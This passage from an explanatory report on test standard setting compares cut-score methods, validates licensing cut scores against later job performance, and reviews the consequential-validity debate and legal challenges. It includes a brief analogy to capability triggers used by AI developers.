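Other disagreements are harder to explain. The two panels of accountants in Pitoniak's study also used a method called Item Cluster, in which they judged candidates' patterns of answers to small groups of questions. The panels agreed with each other much better using Item Cluster than Direct Consensus, but their Item Cluster cut scores were much lower. The Direct Consensus cut scores would have produced pass rates closer to the exam's usual ones, though those rates are only the product of an earlier cut score. Neither the panels' closer agreement nor the more usual pass rates give the board a strong reason to choose one method over the other.

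If nobody can explain why two methods disagree, the performance standard may be too vague to show which result is right, as North Carolina's was for Level 5. A third method would then probably add another cut score without resolving the disagreement.

### The National Assessment's achievement levels

The best-known American dispute over cut scores concerns the basic, proficient and advanced levels of the National Assessment of Educational Progress. A National Academy of Education panel called the procedure for setting them "fundamentally flawed" in 1993, and a National Research Council panel used the same words in 1998. Linn, who reports both verdicts, was an author of the 1993 report. The 1993 panel objected above all to the Angoff method. According to *The standard setting process*, by Kampa, Wagner and Köller, the panel held that standard-setting panelists have no basis for estimating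 what percentage of barely competent students would answer a question correctly, and called making such estimates "an unreasonable cognitive task". The National Academies' *Measuring Literacy* cites the 1993 report among works that disagreed about how to resolve widely different cut scores from different methods.

Several prominent specialists, including Cizek and Kane, defended both the procedure and the levels. The criticism also prompted many studies comparing versions of the Angoff method with alternatives. According to Kampa and colleagues, the Angoff versions did better or about equally well. This only partly answers the criticism, because most of the alternatives also ask panelists to judge how students will do on particular questions. If people are bad at that, all these methods will be less accurate, and their errors may be in the same direction.

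The dispute was also about whether the standard itself was too high, which a second method could not have settled. When the levels first appeared in 1990, a fourth grader had to score at about the 87th percentile in mathematics to count as proficient. Lesley's *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board* quotes Chester Finn, who chaired the panel that adopted the levels in 1992, as saying that they were meant to be aspirational. The government's statistics agency warns readers that "proficient" does not mean performing at grade level. A cut score at the 87th percentile may represent an aspiration well but still mislead parents who take "proficient" in its ordinary sense.

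A National Academies committee evaluated the levels again in 2017. It recommended checking that the test's content, the descriptions of the levels and the cut scores matched one another. Once they did, it recommended removing the levels' "trial" label. Under federal law, the levels are used on a trial basis until the Commissioner for Education Statistics finds them reasonable, valid and informative to the public. As of June 2026, the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB) was still responsible for setting them.

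### When agreement proves little

Two methods, like two panels, can agree because they share a mistake, such as a faulty description of the standard. Using the same panelists for both methods adds another risk, since people who have just set a cut score of 65 with one method may steer towards 65 with the next.

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl describe a school district whose teachers used three methods to set cut scores, after discussing once what the levels meant. For Level 3, the methods recommended 62, 66 and 63 percent of the available marks, which Davis-Becker and Buckendahl count as support for the result's reliability rather than its validity. For Level 4, the cut scores were 85, 95 and 77 percent. Disagreement is more informative in a study like this, because different panelists or level descriptions can't explain it.

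A second method that doesn't use panelists can provide a more independent check. Feseker, Gnambs and Artelt (2021), in *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency*, tried this with reading tests from the German National Educational Panel Study. Eleven experts had used the Bookmark method to set cut scores for low literacy. The researchers compared those cut scores with the results of a constrained mixture Rasch model, which sorts people into a few groups of similar ability based on their pattern of answers. They counted the weakest group as having low literacy.

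| | Ninth graders | Adults, first sample | Adults, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 13,897 | 5,335 | 3,145 |
| Low literacy by Bookmark | 5.0% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Low literacy by the model | 6.4% | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Placed there by only one method, out of all placed there by either | 25% | 41% | 12% |

The last row is the most useful. The two methods classified more than 98 percent of the ninth graders the same way, but a method that placed no one in the low-literacy group would have agreed with Bookmark on about 95 percent of them. The two methods disagreed about a quarter of the ninth graders whom at least one of them placed in that group.

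Both adult samples took the same test with the same Bookmark cut score, but the Bookmark method and the model agreed well in one sample and much less well in the other. The difference therefore came from a shift in the model's boundary. Feseker and colleagues suspect that the first sample had too few weak readers for the model to separate them into their own group. A performance standard shouldn't depend on who takes the test, so the model's boundary is a doubtful way to check a standard.

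The model also required human judgement. Its measures of fit were mostly best with five or six groups, but the researchers chose four for the ninth graders and three for the adults, partly so that every group would contain at least 5 percent of the sample. A different choice could have moved the boundary of the weakest group. An ordinary model with a continuous range of ability fitted the answers about as well, so there is little reason to think that poor readers form a distinct group. Still, the model shared no panelists with the Bookmark exercise, so its close agreement with Bookmark in the second adult sample is better evidence than agreement from another panel would have been.

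### Averaging, choosing or reporting a range

Averaging is the simplest way to reconcile conflicting cut scores. It works well if the methods err in opposite directions by similar amounts. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl make roughly this case for Level 4 in their school district. They suspect that the Angoff figure of 95 was too high because panelists had little room left at the top of the scale. They also suspect that the contrasting-groups figure of 77 was too low because teachers had placed some Level 3 students in Level 4. They therefore recommend aiming for the middle of the range, 86. Without such an argument, an average gives a badly run method as much influence as a good one.

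The choice of standard-setting method greatly affects students' results. Under the Angoff cut scores, 8 percent of students would have reached Level 4, compared with 42 percent under the contrasting-groups cut scores.

Another approach is to choose the method with the best rationale. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl offer 15 questions for judging this, such as whether the panelists were qualified and whether the organisers ran the method as designed. In the district, the third method did badly on these questions because the organisers had left out part of it, given less training in it and shown panelists no data. Its results therefore deserved less weight. The intended use of the test can also be a reason to prefer one result. Feseker and colleagues suggest using a stricter definition of low literacy to study whether low literacy lasts, and the model's broader definition to decide whom to help.

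A board may look at the cut scores first and find the rationale afterwards. To prevent this, some specialists suggest fixing the weight of each method in advance. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl object that nobody knows how well a method has worked until it has been carried out. A board could meet both concerns by agreeing beforehand on questions about how well each method worked, and having reviewers answer them before they see any cut scores.

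Reporting a range is the most candid option when no method is clearly better. Kentucky could have reported that between 15 and 57 percent of elementary pupils were proficient in reading, although a range that wide might be of little use to legislators. Linn prefers to avoid cut scores when nobody has to pass or fail. A state could instead report the share of students who now score above the median of an earlier year, which measures progress without having to define "proficient". A licensing board can't do without a cut score, because it has to pass or fail every candidate.

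## Checking a licensing cut score against later job performance

A licensing board sets a cut score to keep people who would do harm out of a profession, so the most direct check is to see how people with different scores do the job. In the ideal study, the board would license everyone who took the exam, hide the scores from employers, and count serious mistakes at each score for several years. No board will do this, because it would mean letting people it considers unsafe treat patients. Researchers have to study the people who passed and infer how the others would have done. (An AI developer that adds safeguards whenever a model reaches a trigger has a similar gap in its evidence, since nobody sees what the model would have done without them.)

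### Missing outcomes below the line

Studying only the people who passed makes a test look weaker than it is. Take the earlier hiring test, whose scores correlate at 0.5 with job performance among all applicants. If the employer hires the top half, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.33, because their scores are closer together. The general formula is

correlation among those hired = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

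where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. For the top half of a bell curve, u is about 0.60.

Researchers can run the formula backwards to get from 0.33 to 0.5. But the formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to performance on both sides of the cut score, and a board checking its cut score can't assume that. Performance might drop sharply just below the cut score or stay much the same for another twenty points, and the data on people who passed would look the same in either case.

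Good measures of job performance are also scarce. Whether a patient dies depends mostly on how ill the patient was, and medical boards discipline few doctors. Complaints are more common, but some kinds of doctor attract more of them regardless of competence.

### Doctors' scores and their later records

The most informative study of this kind, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), followed 3,424 doctors who took a new Canadian clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. In this exam, candidates examine and talk to people trained to play patients. By March 2005, the doctors had practised for six and a half years on average, and regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them.

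| Communication score | Doctors | Upheld complaints per 100 years of practice | Adjusted rate, compared with the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 457 | 853 | 4.26 | 1.52 |
| 457 to 518 | 847 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| 519 to 575 | 867 | 2.68 | 1.06 |
| Above 575 | 857 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

A doctor in the bottom quarter could expect an upheld complaint about every 23 years, compared with every 40 years in the top quarter. The adjusted rates account for sex, specialty, country of training and province. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that the excess complaints in the bottom quarter make up 10 percent of all upheld complaints. Refusing to license any of those 853 doctors might therefore have prevented about a tenth of the complaints, but it would have excluded a quarter of the doctors.

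The study offers much less support for the exam's actual cut score. Doctors passed or failed on their overall score, and a drop of two standard deviations in that score was associated with only 19 percent more complaints (95% confidence interval 0 to 42 percent). The scores for problem-solving and for taking a history and examining the patient had no relation to complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended a separate minimum score for communication but didn't suggest what it should be. They thought the exam would need 10 to 14 communication cases, instead of three or four, to measure communication reliably enough.

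Complaints are also an uneven measure of job performance. After adjustment, doctors in Quebec had about half the complaint rate of doctors in Ontario, and surgeons had more than twice the rate of medical specialists. Both gaps are larger than the one between the best and worst communicators, but they are unlikely to reflect equally large differences in competence. Most of the complaints were not very serious. About 10 percent led regulators to recommend discipline or more training, and the rest ended in warnings.

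A smaller study, *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians’ Future Performance* (2024), looked at a written exam that Canadian doctors usually take at the end of medical school. It covers 539 family physicians in Alberta, 38 of whom had at least one complaint that the regulator did not dismiss. Each point lost on the exam raised the odds of such a complaint by 0.6 percent. The published increase for a drop of 100 points, or one standard deviation, is 60 percent, but this figure adds the per-point increases instead of compounding them. Compounding gives about 80 percent, which would raise an average doctor's risk from 7 percent to about 12 percent. The true figure could be very different, because there were only 38 cases and the model had eight predictors.

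American studies are much larger and point the same way. John Norcini and colleagues studied 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019, under 1,765 doctors. They reported in 2023 that a licensing score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.5 percent lower odds that a patient would die in hospital. If 30 patients in a thousand would normally die, that is one or two fewer deaths. The researchers included staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exams. *Journal Club* (2024), by the medical commentator The Sheriff of Sodium, takes nearly 45 minutes to go through its criticisms of the study. Patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, so doctors with higher scores may have treated people who were easier to save, in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

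In 2017, Monica Cuddy and colleagues studied disciplinary action among 164,725 graduates of American medical schools. State medical boards had disciplined 1.3 percent of them. A score one standard deviation higher on the licensing exam's second step, a test of clinical knowledge, was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of discipline.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that the exams measure something that matters to patients. They are much weaker evidence about where to set the cut score, since a single slope like Cuddy's is compatible with any cut score.

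### People who worked despite a low score

To learn how people who score below the cut score perform on the job, researchers need people who scored there and still went on to practise. The easiest to find are those who failed once and passed later. Among the doctors Tamblyn studied, 230 failed the clinical skills exam on their first attempt, and 178 of them eventually passed. An earlier Alberta study, from 2020, found that doctors who passed the written exam the first time had significantly fewer complaints than those who did not.

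People who fail an exam and later pass it are not typical of everyone who fails, though. They persisted, and they probably studied more. If they do the job as well as people who passed the first time, the cut score may be needlessly high, or failing may have made them learn what they were missing. Some of them were also competent all along and scored below their ability the first time.

Data on the 52 doctors in Tamblyn's study who never passed are closer to what a board would want. The provinces licensed them anyway because the requirement was new. But at the average rate, 52 doctors would have had about ten upheld complaints in total. A rate 40 percent higher would have added only four, which could easily be chance. Low scorers are also harder to trace. Tamblyn and colleagues could not link 8.6 percent of the people who took the exam to later records. Of these, 15.7 percent had not passed,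 compared with 1.8 percent of the people they could link.

A cut score can also be checked using data from a place with a lower one. Missouri passes bar candidates at 260 and Texas at 270, so Missouri lawyers who scored 260 to 269 could indicate how candidates who narrowly fail in Texas would perform as lawyers. The safest comparison is between these lawyers and Missouri lawyers who scored 270 to 279. Comparing the two states' discipline rates would be much less useful, because the states may differ in how readily they discipline lawyers, as Ontario and Quebec seem to with doctors.

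Checking a bar exam's cut score against later job performance requires individual scores, which bar authorities rarely release. In a disputed 2019 article, *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Robert Anderson and Derek Muller projected that a lower passing score in California would admit lawyers with a substantially higher probability of discipline during their careers. They had only public data, so they used indirect measures of exam performance. They acknowledged that these measures predicted discipline only modestly, and asked the State Bar to repeat the calculation with its own records. Discipline is a doubtful criterion here too, since lawyers are often disciplined for neglecting clients or mishandling clients' money, and a bar exam doesn't test diligence or honesty very well.

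### What a regression discontinuity can and can't show

Candidates who score one point above a cut score are almost the same as those who score one point below, except that they passed. If the two groups' later lives differ sharply, passing is probably the reason. Regression discontinuity is a method that uses this to estimate the effect of passing or failing. In its simplest form, researchers fit

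y = f(x) + βF

where x is a candidate's distance from the passing score, f is a smooth curve that may have a different slope on each side, F is 1 for those who failed and 0 for those who passed, and y is the later outcome. The size of the jump at the line is β.

Alexis Orellana and Marcus Winters of Boston University applied this method to Connecticut's Praxis II tests, which cover the subjects candidates will teach (*Study of Content Area Licensure Assessments for Teacher Certification*, Connecticut State Department of Education, 2024). The outcome was whether a candidate ever obtained a teaching certificate. Of those who just passed at the first attempt, 82 percent did, compared with 75 percent of those who just failed. The estimate of β was −6.6 percentage points (standard error 1.3). It was −8.9 points for certificates in science, technology and mathematics and −10.7 for special education.

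These figures measure how much failing once keeps people out of teaching, not how well anyone teaches. If Connecticut raised its passing scores by ten points, the same method would probably show a similar drop ten points higher, whether or not the new scores were better.

Looking instead for a jump in pupils' results at the cut score would not help much. Two candidates a point apart know about the same amount, so any jump would mostly reflect how failing and retaking the test affects a teacher. To check its cut score, a state needs to know how well people who score right at it teach, and whether that is good enough.

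Orellana and Winters studied teaching separately by estimating how much each teacher added to pupils' scores in mathematics and English in grades 3 to 8. Pupils gained an extra 0.0081 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.0052 in English when their teacher had scored one standard deviation higher on Praxis II. These effects are tiny. If the same relationship holds below the passing score, pupils whose teachers fell half a standard deviation short would gain about 0.004 standard deviations less in mathematics than pupils whose teachers just passed. Lowering the passing scores by half a standard deviation would give the state roughly 25 more certified teachers a year. But the estimate is based only on people who became teachers, and it leaves out everything a teacher does that the pupils' tests don't measure.

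Neither analysis tested the department's conclusion that its passing standards "appear to rightly differentiate" candidates who are just qualified from those who are not quite qualified. The first would have produced much the same result with a different cut score, and the second found hardly any difference between high and low scorers. Orellana and Winters were more careful, and advised states to examine whether their cut scores represent the minimum they expect new teachers to know.

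Suppose a state used such a slope to set a cut score for teachers whose pupils gain 0.01 standard deviations more than average. A teacher would have to score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics and about 1.9 in English. The English cut score would be much higher only because the English test predicts less well, which is a reason to trust it less. Andrew Ho, a testing specialist at Harvard, objects to setting standards by prediction on these grounds. A performance standard is a level on a scale, and this approach uses the same evidence to justify the scale and to choose the level, so weaker evidence for the scale changes the level.

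### Bounding a cut score from above and below

Kane suggests a more modest use for outcome data, which is to rule out cut scores that are clearly too high or too low. This requires a curve of harm against exam score, like the dose curves in the drug analogy. If harm levels off at a low rate among high scorers, setting the cut score above the point where it levels off turns more people away without protecting anyone, so that point is an upper bound. Harm may also level off at a high rate among low scorers. Everyone in that range is about equally dangerous, so a board that wants to exclude any of them has reason to exclude them all, and the top of the range is a lower bound.

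Suppose a nursing board knew the error rate of nurses at every score, including nurses it would normally refuse to license. The figures here are invented. For the third column, we assume that nurses who score 80 or above would replace those refused. These higher-scoring nurses make five serious errors per 100 nurses a year.

| Exam score | Serious errors a year per 100 nurses | Errors avoided by refusing 100 such nurses | Nurses refused per error avoided |
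|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 | 30 | 25 | 4 |
| 60 to 64 | 29 | 24 | 4 |
| 65 to 69 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| 70 to 74 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 75 to 79 | 6 | 1 | 100 |
| 80 and above | 5 | 0 | – |

Nearly all of the improvement comes between the low sixties and the high seventies. A cut score of 55 makes little sense, because nurses who score 62 are just as dangerous as those who score 52, and a cut score of 85 makes no sense because there is little improvement left by that point. This leaves a range from about 65 to 75, which the curve can't be used to narrow. A board that would refuse up to five nurses to prevent one serious error a year should choose 65, one that would refuse ten should choose 70, and one that would refuse twenty should choose 75. The board also has to consider whether high scorers would fill the places, because patients might be worse off with the higher cut score if the posts stayed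 empty.

A real board would see only part of this table. With a cut score of 70, it would have the last three rows. It could tell that raising the score much above 75 would be pointless, but it would not know that the error rate levels off at 30, so it could not find the lower bound. With a cut score of 85, it would see a flat error rate and could reasonably suspect that it was turning good nurses away, but it would not know how far it could safely lower the score. Studies of licensed people are therefore better for detecting a cut score that is too high than for finding the lowest safe one.

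Real curves are also harder to interpret. Tamblyn and colleagues expected that complaints might rise sharply below some minimum level of communication, so they tested the shape of their curve. They found no significant departure from a straight line for communication, even though the rates in the table look fairly flat above the bottom quarter. This is weak evidence against a threshold, because the reliability of the communication score was only about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many poor communicators must have scored in the middle and many good ones near the bottom, which would make even a sharp threshold look like a gentle slope.

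They did find a bend in the relationship between complaints and clinical decision-making, which the written exam measures. Complaints rose as scores fell from 600 to 450 and showed no systematic change outside that range. These scores appear to be the two bounds Kane is looking for, but they are so far apart that they leave the choice of cut score almost entirely to judgement. Decision-making scores averaged 525 with a standard deviation of 76, so about two-thirds of the doctors fell between the bounds, and a cut score at the upper bound would have failed roughly five in six.

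### How fit a firefighter has to be

Physical work ought to be an easier case, since researchers can measure what the job demands without waiting for complaints. Kane's minimum for firefighters, 33.5 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram per minute, is an estimate of this kind. (The article in The Bar Examiner misprints the unit as milligrams.)

Sothmann, Saupe and Jasenof, who also worked on that estimate, later worked with other colleagues to check such figures against real fires. They recorded firefighters' heart rates during emergencies and used treadmill tests to convert these into oxygen use. On average, the firefighters used 25.6 milliliters, or 63 percent of their maximum. Other studies had used simulated fires to derive requirements of 33.5 to 42.0 milliliters, which the researchers judged appropriate.

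Cut scores at the two ends of that range would exclude very different shares of firefighters. The firefighters in the study had an average capacity of 40.0, with a standard deviation of 6.5. If capacity follows a bell curve, about 16 percent of firefighters like them would fall below 33.5, and 62 percent would fall below 42.0. Another study, *Characterization of the physical demands of firefighting*, recommends 45 for applicants, which would exclude nearly four in five firefighters like these. The hardest operations in that study required 41.5 milliliters on average, but 90 percent of the demanding ones required only 23. Someone with a capacity of 45 would do the hardest work at 92 percent of their maximum and most of the rest at about half. Whether every crew member must be able to do the hardest work, or only some of them, depends on how a fire department wants to run its crews.

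The International Association of Fire Fighters, a union, makes a similar point in *NFPA 1580 Cardiorespiratory fitness* (2026). It argues that people often mistake the peak demand in a simulation for the minimum that the job requires. It opposes treating 12 METs as that minimum, which is twelve times the body's oxygen use at rest, or about 42 milliliters per kilogram of body weight per minute. According to the union, a substantial proportion of active firefighters fall below 12 METs because of normal ageing and still have full operational status.

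In this case, unusually, many people already work below the proposed line. But their operational status is a fairly weak criterion. It shows that their departments have kept them on duty, but they may not yet have met a fire that tested their limits, and fitter colleagues may be covering for them. The union also has an interest in protecting its members' jobs. A department could learn more by timing firefighters with capacities from 30 to 50 through the same simulated rescue. If the times stopped improving at 38, a line at 42 would be hard to defend. If they kept improving up to 50, the department would have to decide how slow a rescue it would accept.

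## Whether the effects of a cut score belong to its validity

A fire department that raises its fitness requirement may get faster rescues, but it may also have fewer firefighters and longer waits for a fire engine. Testing specialists disagree about whether an effect like the longer waits is evidence about the requirement's validity. Specialists who count such effects often use the term "consequential validity" for the part of validity that depends on what happens when people use a test.

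The dispute goes back to the late 1980s and is partly about terminology. *The great validity debate* (Newton and Baird, 2016) introduced a set of papers from all sides. None of the contributors denied that somebody has to evaluate both what a test's scores mean and how people use the test, but they disagreed about whether to call both jobs validation.

### A county with half its midwives

In a hypothetical case, a state raises the passing score on its midwifery exam from 65 to 75. The new cut score separates candidates who can manage a birth safely without help from those who cannot, with few errors in either direction. In one rural county, the change reduces the number of midwives from 40 to 20. The county has 2,000 births a year, and each midwife can attend 50.

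| Who attends the birth | Serious injuries per 1,000 births |
|---|---|
| A midwife who scored 75 or more | 2 |
| A midwife who scored 65 to 74 | 6 |
| A hospital in the next town | 3 |
| Nobody qualified | 10 |

With the old cut score, the county had eight serious injuries a year, two under the stronger midwives and six under the weaker ones. With the new cut score of 75, it has five if the other thousand mothers can reach a hospital and twelve if they have no help. The exam and the midwives' abilities are the same in both cases. If there is no hospital within reach, is the new cut score invalid, or valid but unwise?

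### The case for including effects

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, defined validity as a judgement about how well the evidence supports both the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them. People give tests to achieve something, so judging those actions requires looking at their results, including unintended ones. Messick treated these results as one more kind of evidence, alongside content and correlations, rather than as a separate type of validity.

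He also held that bad effects make a use invalid only if they come from a fault in the test, such as leaving out something important or measuring something irrelevant. If the midwifery exam used such difficult English that competent immigrant midwives failed it, the shortage would be evidence of invalidity. But the exam has no such fault, and Messick calls the bad effects of accurate testing "problems of social policy". So the best-known advocate of including consequences would probably not call the cut score invalid. He would still want the board to weigh the shortage, and he suggests comparing testing with other ways of reaching the same goal. For example, the board could find out what it would cost to train the 20 refused midwives up to the standard.

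Shepard went further in a 2016 article, arguing that a test's purpose should matter when people evaluate the test as well as when they build it. Everyone agrees that the purpose should govern the design (a placement test, for instance, has to be most precise near its cut score), and validation checks whether the design was good enough. A purpose is also a claim that using the test will do some good, and checking that claim requires looking for harm as well.

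Shepard's main example is a National Research Council panel, which Messick helped lead, that studied special education in 1982. Schools placed children in special classes to teach them more effectively. The panel concluded that even a good measure of a child's abilities was not valid for making these placements if the placements didn't work. By the same reasoning, if the purpose of a midwife's licence is to keep mothers and babies safe, a cut score of 75 is valid for that purpose in a county with a hospital nearby and invalid in one without. Shepard doesn't count the cost of the test, though, or whether a school district can afford enough computers to run it.

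### The case for keeping them apart

James Popham replied to the advocates of the broad view in 1997 that test makers should study the effects of using a test but should not call this "consequential validity". He argued that validity is the accuracy of an inference from a score, and that an inference is no less accurate when people act on it in foolish or cruel ways.

Cizek reaches a similar conclusion in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. He argues that the meaning of a score and its use need different kinds of evidence. A biology test's close match to the curriculum doesn't show that schools should withhold diplomas from students who fail it. If the diploma rule drives students out of school, the test still matches the curriculum just as well. Strong evidence about meaning can't make up for weak evidence about use, or the reverse, so Cizek thinks the two can't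 be combined in a single verdict. He adds that nobody has ever managed it, although Messick's definition calls for it.

Shepard answers that the combined evaluations do exist, but as programmes of research rather than single publications. She also argues that evidence about meaning already depends on use. Researchers checking a test against the curriculum should use the new curriculum if the test measures progress towards new state standards, but the one students were taught if it decides who graduates. Her example shows that Cizek's two questions are connected, but not that they always have the same answer. In the county without a hospital, Popham and Cizek could say that the cut score is valid and that the board should not use it.

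Shepard also argues that specialists have taught courts and legislators that a valid test is adequate for its purpose, and that giving them a narrower meaning now is a "bait-and-switch tactic." A legislator who hears that the midwifery cut score is valid may well assume that it makes births safer. But Newton and Baird report that another contributor, Koretz, doubted whether people understand the broad meaning, despite persistent attempts to teach it.

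### Kane and the 2014 *Standards*

Kane's interpretation/use argument ends in a decision, and he holds that a decision rule has to be judged partly by its results. Shepard retells his example of a test that sends college students to either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The rule is justified only if high scorers do well in calculus and would not have done even better by taking the remedial course first. In the midwifery case, the inference that people who score above 75 are competent would meet Kane's standard, but the rule of refusing everyone else would fail it where there is no hospital.

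The 2014 *Standards* define validity as the degree to which theory and evidence justify a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. People on different sides of the dispute accept this definition. According to Newton and Baird, Geisinger defended it as narrow and Sireci defended it as broad.

The details are close to Messick's limit. An effect bears on validity only if it can be traced to a fault in the test, though other effects may still be reasons not to use the test. But anyone who recommends a test because it will produce a particular benefit needs evidence of that benefit, and one of the examples given is keeping unqualified people out of a profession. The midwifery board could therefore still claim that people who score above 75 are competent, but it would need evidence to claim that refusing the others makes births safer. In the county without a hospital, the evidence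 is against that claim.

### Why the dispute matters more for cut scores

Cizek quotes a medical comparison by William Mehrens in which a man has a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is separate from the consequences of any treatment.

This is convincing about the reading, but somebody also had to decide what counts as "raised". Doctors have commonly used 4 nanograms per millilitre as the cutoff. Some men below that level have cancer and many above it do not, so a lower cutoff would find more cancers but also send more healthy men for biopsies. Arguing for 3 rather than 4 requires judging how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, and both are effects of the cutoff.

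Cizek's classification of evidence leads to the same difficulty. He puts the rates of wrongful passes and wrongful failures under the justification of use, not under validity. But cut scores on the same test differ mainly in those rates. If the rates are outside validity, so is nearly every argument for or against a passing score of 75.

A defender of the narrow view could reply that the board should settle the performance standard first. Once it has decided what a midwife must be able to do, whether 75 marks that level is a factual question, and the distance to the nearest hospital is irrelevant. This is right, so one of Kane's two assumptions, that the cut score corresponds to the standard, can be tested without considering effects. His other assumption, that the standard suits the decision, can't be. Whether a midwife should be able to treat a severe haemorrhage alone, or only recognise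 one and call for help, depends on how far away the help is.

Some cut scores, such as the National Assessment's levels, only describe survey results and aren't used to make decisions about anyone. It makes sense to judge these mainly by whether the descriptions are true. But a licensing cut score exists to determine who may practise, so it is hard to call one well placed without saying what it achieves.

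### What failing a graduation test did in Massachusetts

Somebody has to measure the effects of a cut score, whether or not they count as part of its validity. In *The Consequences of High School Exit Examinations for Low-Performing Urban Students*, Papay, Murnane and Willett (2010) used regression discontinuity to compare Massachusetts students who barely passed a mathematics test in tenth grade with students who barely failed it. The students were due to graduate in 2006 and had to pass the test to do so.

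Barely failing reduced low-income urban students' chance of graduating on time by 8 percentage points. The researchers found no effect on suburban students or on better-off urban students. Of the students who failed, 89 percent retook the test. Low-income urban students were as likely to retake it as suburban students with similar scores, but much less likely to pass. Sean Reardon and colleagues, who studied California's graduation test in the same year, found that failing had no sizeable effect on whether students near the passing score stayed in school or graduated, so the Massachusetts result may not hold elsewhere.

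Students with nearly the same score fared differently depending on where they lived and how much money their families had. The urban students may have gotten less help before the retest, which would be a problem with the schools and not the test. The test may also have misjudged some of them, which Messick would want to rule out before calling the harm a matter of policy. If the state had defended the test as a way to get help to students who needed it, Shepard could count the result against the test's validity for that purpose even if every score was accurate.

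The estimate can also be used to roughly predict the harm from raising the passing score. If raising the score caused another 1,000 low-income urban students to fail, and the 8-point effect applied to all of them, about 80 fewer would graduate on time. Whether the increase is still worthwhile depends on how much mathematics the higher requirement leads students to learn, and how much that learning helps them.

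*Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025), a guide that counts the impact of different cut points as validity evidence, reports that only 5 to 20 percent of health-education studies include any evidence about consequences. Consequences have been an official source of validity evidence since the 1999 *Standards*, but official recognition has not been enough to make people study them, perhaps partly because effects take years to appear. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* recommends starting with evidence about a test's design and questioning the programme more closely as evidence about consequences comes in.

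### Moving the line for convenience

If effects count towards validity, a board could move its cut score whenever the results were awkward and call the new one more valid. It might face pressure to do so from hospitals that want more staff or education departments that dislike high failure rates. Panelists can feel similar pressure. D'Brot's *A System of Performance Standards* describes how a panelist worried about what the results will mean for schools may recommend a lower cut score and try to bring the other panelists' recommendations down too. The panel's cut score then looks like a judgement about what students should know, although it is partly a judgement about school policy.

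D'Brot suggests having a separate committee review the consequences after the panel has finished. Panelists could then leave the consequences to the committee, and outsiders could compare the cut scores before and after the review. North Carolina's published record allows such a comparison.

Requiring evidence of effects is more useful than leaving effects out of validity, which would still let a board move the line and defend the change as wise policy. A midwifery board that wants to go back to 65 should have to produce the injury figures and accept that the same figures support 75 in counties with a hospital. It should rely only on effects that the licence is meant to influence, such as injuries to mothers and babies, and not on the incomes of midwives who are already licensed. It should also admit that it is licensing people who can't yet manage a birth safely without help, because the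 alternative is worse. If it instead announced that 65 marks competence, it would be making a false claim about the scores to defend a reasonable decision.

### The effects of a capability trigger

A capability trigger can delay useful products, such as a model that helps biologists design vaccines. The delay is a reason to ask whether the benefits of the precautions outweigh their drawbacks at that level of capability, but it is not evidence about whether the model can do what the trigger describes or whether that ability is dangerous. Kaplan's objection that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning also concerns a drawback of the limit.

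A trigger may also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, which does affect what the results mean. Suppose the operational cutoff is breaking into six of ten simulated company networks, and a model manages four. This is fairly good evidence that the model has not reached the trigger if engineers spent a month trying to draw out its abilities, but very weak evidence if they stopped after two days because a higher result would have delayed the release. Shepard describes a similar problem in schools, where drilling pupils in the format of a high-stakes test inflates their scores, though developers, unlike schools, benefit from low scores. Less thorough testing would be a validity problem even on Popham's narrow definition, because it makes the inference from the score less accurate.

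Developers also have more reason than a licensing board to move a cutoff for convenience, because they bear the cost of delay themselves. A developer might raise its cutoff from six networks to eight because the safeguards are expensive. It could try to defend the change by weighing that expense against the expected harm, but the expense is not evidence that a model that breaks into seven networks is less dangerous than the developer had thought.

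## How courts have judged cut scores

Someone who fails a test can sometimes challenge the cut score in an American court. They have to show that the cut score broke a particular law, not merely that it may be in the wrong place. The law they choose largely determines how much evidence the people defending the cut score need.

### How a cut score gets to court

Students who sue over being denied a diploma usually rely on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Its due process clause requires a state to give students enough notice of a graduation test and forbids arbitrary or fundamentally unfair requirements. The amendment also guarantees equal protection, but to win on that ground students must generally prove that the state meant to discriminate or was carrying forward the effects of earlier segregation.

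People can also challenge tests under two parts of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money, and Title VII covers employment. Most of these challenges allege disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral rule excludes many more people from one group than from another, and they don't require proof of intent to discriminate. In a Title VII case, applicants first show the disparity, and the employer must then show that its requirement is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The applicants can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity.

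Federal agencies generally infer a disparity when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Whether a test satisfies this four-fifths rule depends partly on the cut score. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cut score two standard deviations below the stronger group's average passes 98 percent of that group and 93 percent of the other, which satisfies the rule. A cut score at the stronger group's average passes 50 and 31 percent, which does not, so the employer would have to justify that cut score.

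The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, employers should set cutoff scores that are "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". This ties the cut score to what existing workers can do, which is more concrete than "minimum competence". But it doesn't settle how to measure acceptable proficiency, or whether an employer unhappy with its current workers may set a higher standard.

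### Diplomas in Florida and Texas

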